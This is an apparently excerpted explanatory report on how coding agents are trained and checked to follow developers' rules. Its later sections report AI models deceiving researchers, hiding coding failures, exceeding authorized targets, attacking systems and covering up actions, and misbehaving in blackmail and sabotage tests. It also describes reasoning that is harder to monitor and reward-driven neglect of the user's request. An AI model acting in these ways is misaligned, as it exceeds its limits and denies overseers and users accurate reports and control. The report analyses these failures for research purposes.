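Pyatkin and colleagues applied their method to several small models, including an eight-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. They tested that version on IFEval, which uses types of constraint it had been trained on, and on IFBench, which uses 58 types that were new to it. AlpacaEval 2 measures the general quality of a model's answers.

| Version of Tülu 3 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
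|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewarded for constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewarded for constraints and quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The score on unfamiliar constraints rose by 19 points, but the model still failed more than half the time. The two scores were even further apart before this training, so poor generalization from it doesn't explain the whole difference between 92.2 and 44.6. The new constraints may be harder, or Tülu's earlier training may have favored the older test.

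More varied training helped. Models did better after training on up to five or six constraints at once, even though neither test combines more than three. They did worse when the numbers in the constraints differed between training and testing, for example when they were trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked at least as well as training on exactly those numbers.

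As a side effect, the model sometimes neglected the request itself. One prompt contained a math problem about a flower shop, a minimum length, and a list of words to include. The model repeated the required words in bold, over and over.

To counter this, the team added a reward for general quality, scored by another model. This restored most of the lost quality but kept only about a quarter of the gain on unfamiliar constraints. The comparison is inexact because the version trained with both rewards may have had less training.

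These results are good evidence for the mechanism behind the reward hypothesis, because the same starting model prioritized the constraint or the request depending on which earned points. They don't show that companies neglect developers' rules when they set rewards for coding, and a large coding agent may respond differently from a small chat model.

Scoring by program has much the same limit as a hook, because a rule that can't be checked reliably can't provide a reliable reward. But a trainer can design the task as well as the check. To teach "make the smallest change that fixes the bug", a trainer could insert a one-line bug into working code and measure how much else the agent changed. A developer with a real bug doesn't know in advance how small the fix could be.

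### Which instruction comes first

Pyatkin and colleagues left contradictory constraints out of their training, but a coding agent often has to choose between conflicting instructions. They point to the "instruction hierarchy", a method Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024 for training models to favor instructions from more privileged sources, so a system prompt might take priority over a user's message. The trainer creates a conflict between two sources and rewards the model for following the higher-ranked one. The trainer would also need to swap the two instructions between the sources, as Huang and colleagues did.

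For coding agents, it is hard to decide whose instructions should rank first. If a project's context file bans AI contributions and a user asks for a fix, a model that ranks the user first will write the code, while one that ranks the project first will decline. Either could be right, depending on whether the user plans to submit the fix.

Training a model to defer more to context files could also do harm when those files are out of date, as they were in Xu and Wu's experiment.

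A trainer could instead reward the agent for asking whenever instructions conflict. This would suit cases like Xu and Wu's, where Claude Code nearly always pointed out the conflict but usually followed the outdated file anyway. But some developers in Tang and colleagues' study complained about agents that kept asking for confirmation, so the training would also need tasks in which asking lowers the reward.

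### How Cursor rewards behavior

Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an existing model, and trained it in simulated sessions with the same tools its users' agents have. Besides the main reward for good code, the model gained points for coding style and communication and lost points for clumsy tool use, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished.

Small rewards like these can have large effects if the training algorithm scales them up. Some algorithms divide each attempt's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Suppose all four attempts at a task pass the tests, and one earns an extra 0.01 points for style:

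- The scores are 1, 1, 1 and 1.01, and the best attempt is 1.73 standard deviations above the average.
- If only one attempt had passed, with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, it would also be 1.73 standard deviations above the average.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can make a trivial difference in style count as much as the difference between working and broken code, so Cursor doesn't do it. The size of a reward for following a rule therefore matters, and a tiny reward will have little influence on the model.

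Cursor also deducts points for the amount of work the agent does, including its thinking and its tool calls. If *x* is the amount of work so far, and *k* and *q* are constants, the cost of a little more work is proportional to:

(1 + *kx*)^(−*q*)

With illustrative values of *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, an extra unit of work adds 0.5 points to the penalty when *x* is 3 and 0.1 points when *x* is 99. Extra steps are therefore penalized most on easy tasks, which is meant to make the agent quick on simple requests. But the same penalty could discourage it from running the linter after a one-line fix, even if the context file requires it, unless another reward covers that rule.

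Composer 2 also learns to write better summaries when its context fills up. The final reward applies to its summaries as well as its other output, so training discourages summaries that omit something the task needs. Cursor found that this led to fewer errors than compaction by a separate prompt. But a summary that drops "never push directly to main" would lower the score only if the reward depended on that rule, so a model could become very good at summarizing its work and still lose the user's restrictions.

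Cursor has one test of how well the model follows system prompts, user prompts, rules and skills, and another of whether it can answer a question without editing code. But the *Composer 2 Technical Report* mainly reports results for completing tasks. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3%, up from 44.2% for the previous version. That is a large improvement in ability, but it doesn't show whether compliance also improved.

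### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers whether the model respects warnings and automatic reviews of its actions, and whether it deceives users about code.

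OpenAI based the test of authorized targets on a particular incident, so a score of 0% is weak evidence about other limits, such as a rule in a context file. OpenAI also compared two of its models with each other, which doesn't show how Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 would behave.

Later that month, OpenAI canceled plans to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. It was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. A more capable version can therefore be worse at staying within its limits. In this case, OpenAI protected users by testing the model and not releasing it.

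GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a report that, in OpenAI's own tests, the model was twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen notes that the report's headline omits the comparison model. The size of the problem also depends on the underlying rates, because a rise from 1% to 2% matters much less than one from 20% to 40%.

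Anthropic has described similar problems with its models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude, both in tests and in the company's own use. These examples show that the failures happen but not how often, which a developer needs to know when choosing a model.

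### Does the training carry over?

A company can't train a model on every rule developers will write, so the model has to apply what it learned to new rules. Kutasov and colleagues found that the most obvious kind of training did little to teach this. They generated scenarios similar to the blackmail test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well. Misbehavior on the test scenarios, which included blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%.

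Training on responses that also explained why the bad option was wrong worked much better, lowering the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses lowered it to about 1%. But training on scenarios so close to the test did not reduce misbehavior in a separate, broader set of audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

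Training the model to advise people facing their own ethical dilemmas carried over better. With only three million tokens of these conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 improved as much on the test as it had with 85 million tokens of near-copies, and it did better on the audits. For coding rules, this suggests teaching a model why a team might protect its main branch as well as rewarding it for using pull requests. But skipping a linter is very different from blackmail, so the method would need testing on coding rules.

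Lindsey is more pessimistic about current methods, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, provide evidence on the other side. They had AI agents develop training methods for ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, existing benchmarks already measured all ten failures well, which is not true of compliance with many coding rules.

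Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that what a model learns from an example depends on its earlier training. They trained models on different documents about how a model should behave, then gave them all the same further training, and the models ended up with different values. A company might therefore get more from the same coding examples by first training the model on an explanation of whose rules it should follow and why.

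Training on varied examples and on the reasons behind rules seems to carry over to new cases better than repeated practice at one kind of case. A model trained only on short rules in a context file might still ignore those rules when they appear in a long conversation or a different harness. To find out, a company would have to test the model on rules, wordings and harnesses that it kept out of training.

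### Will better models make tooling unnecessary?

In *Memory Isn't Learning*, Meiklejohn predicts that demand for tools that manage context, run workflows and remind agents of rules will collapse once models admit uncertainty, report their own failures and change their behavior after a mistake. He thinks these tools exist only because models don't yet do these things, and that the real fix is "a model that learns".

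Some of the evidence supports Meiklejohn's prediction. Gillen found that current models follow rules in a context file that the previous generation almost always broke, and developers can remove reminders they no longer need. However, the prediction is mainly about tools that supply text or organize the agent's work. Meiklejohn ends the same post by asking how to build a process around Claude that catches mistakes before they reach users, and tests and gates would be part of that process.

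One reason to keep checks is that they still work when a developer switches models to save money or a vendor replaces one version with another. The new model may comply less, as McMillan found with Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Astra also went wrong, although its predecessor had scored perfectly on OpenAI's test.

Another is that even very good compliance leaves some failures. Suppose an agent follows a rule 99.9% of the time, independently on each occasion, and the rule comes up 200 times a week. The chance of a week without a violation is:

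0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

The agent would break the rule in nearly one week out of five. That hardly matters for a naming convention but would be unacceptable for a rule against deleting the customer database.

Better models make some checks less worthwhile because a gate has fewer failures to prevent. If the chance that a gate prevents a failure falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000, a failure has to do 100 times as much harm to justify the same gate. As models improve, slow, elaborate gates like Meiklejohn's permit system should therefore stop being worthwhile long before branch protection, which takes almost no effort to run.

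Developers also need to know whether a rule held. To be 95% confident that an agent breaks a rule less than once in 1,000 occasions, a developer would need about 3,000 independent trials without a violation. Every trial would need a check that reliably detects violations, and the developer would have to repeat the trials for each new model.

Reading the model's reasoning is unlikely to replace such checks. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models get better at this, developers may learn less from a session log about why an agent broke a rule.

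Most developers can't retrain the model they use. Cursor could retrain Composer 2, its own model, but that model has about a trillion parameters, and training it required computers in several parts of the world. A typical training run by Pyatkin and colleagues took only about a day on eight processors, which many companies could afford, but their models were far smaller than those behind leading coding agents. A team's rules can also change from week to week, so even a company that trains its own model would probably put a new rule in the context file first, and add a check if the agent kept breaking it.
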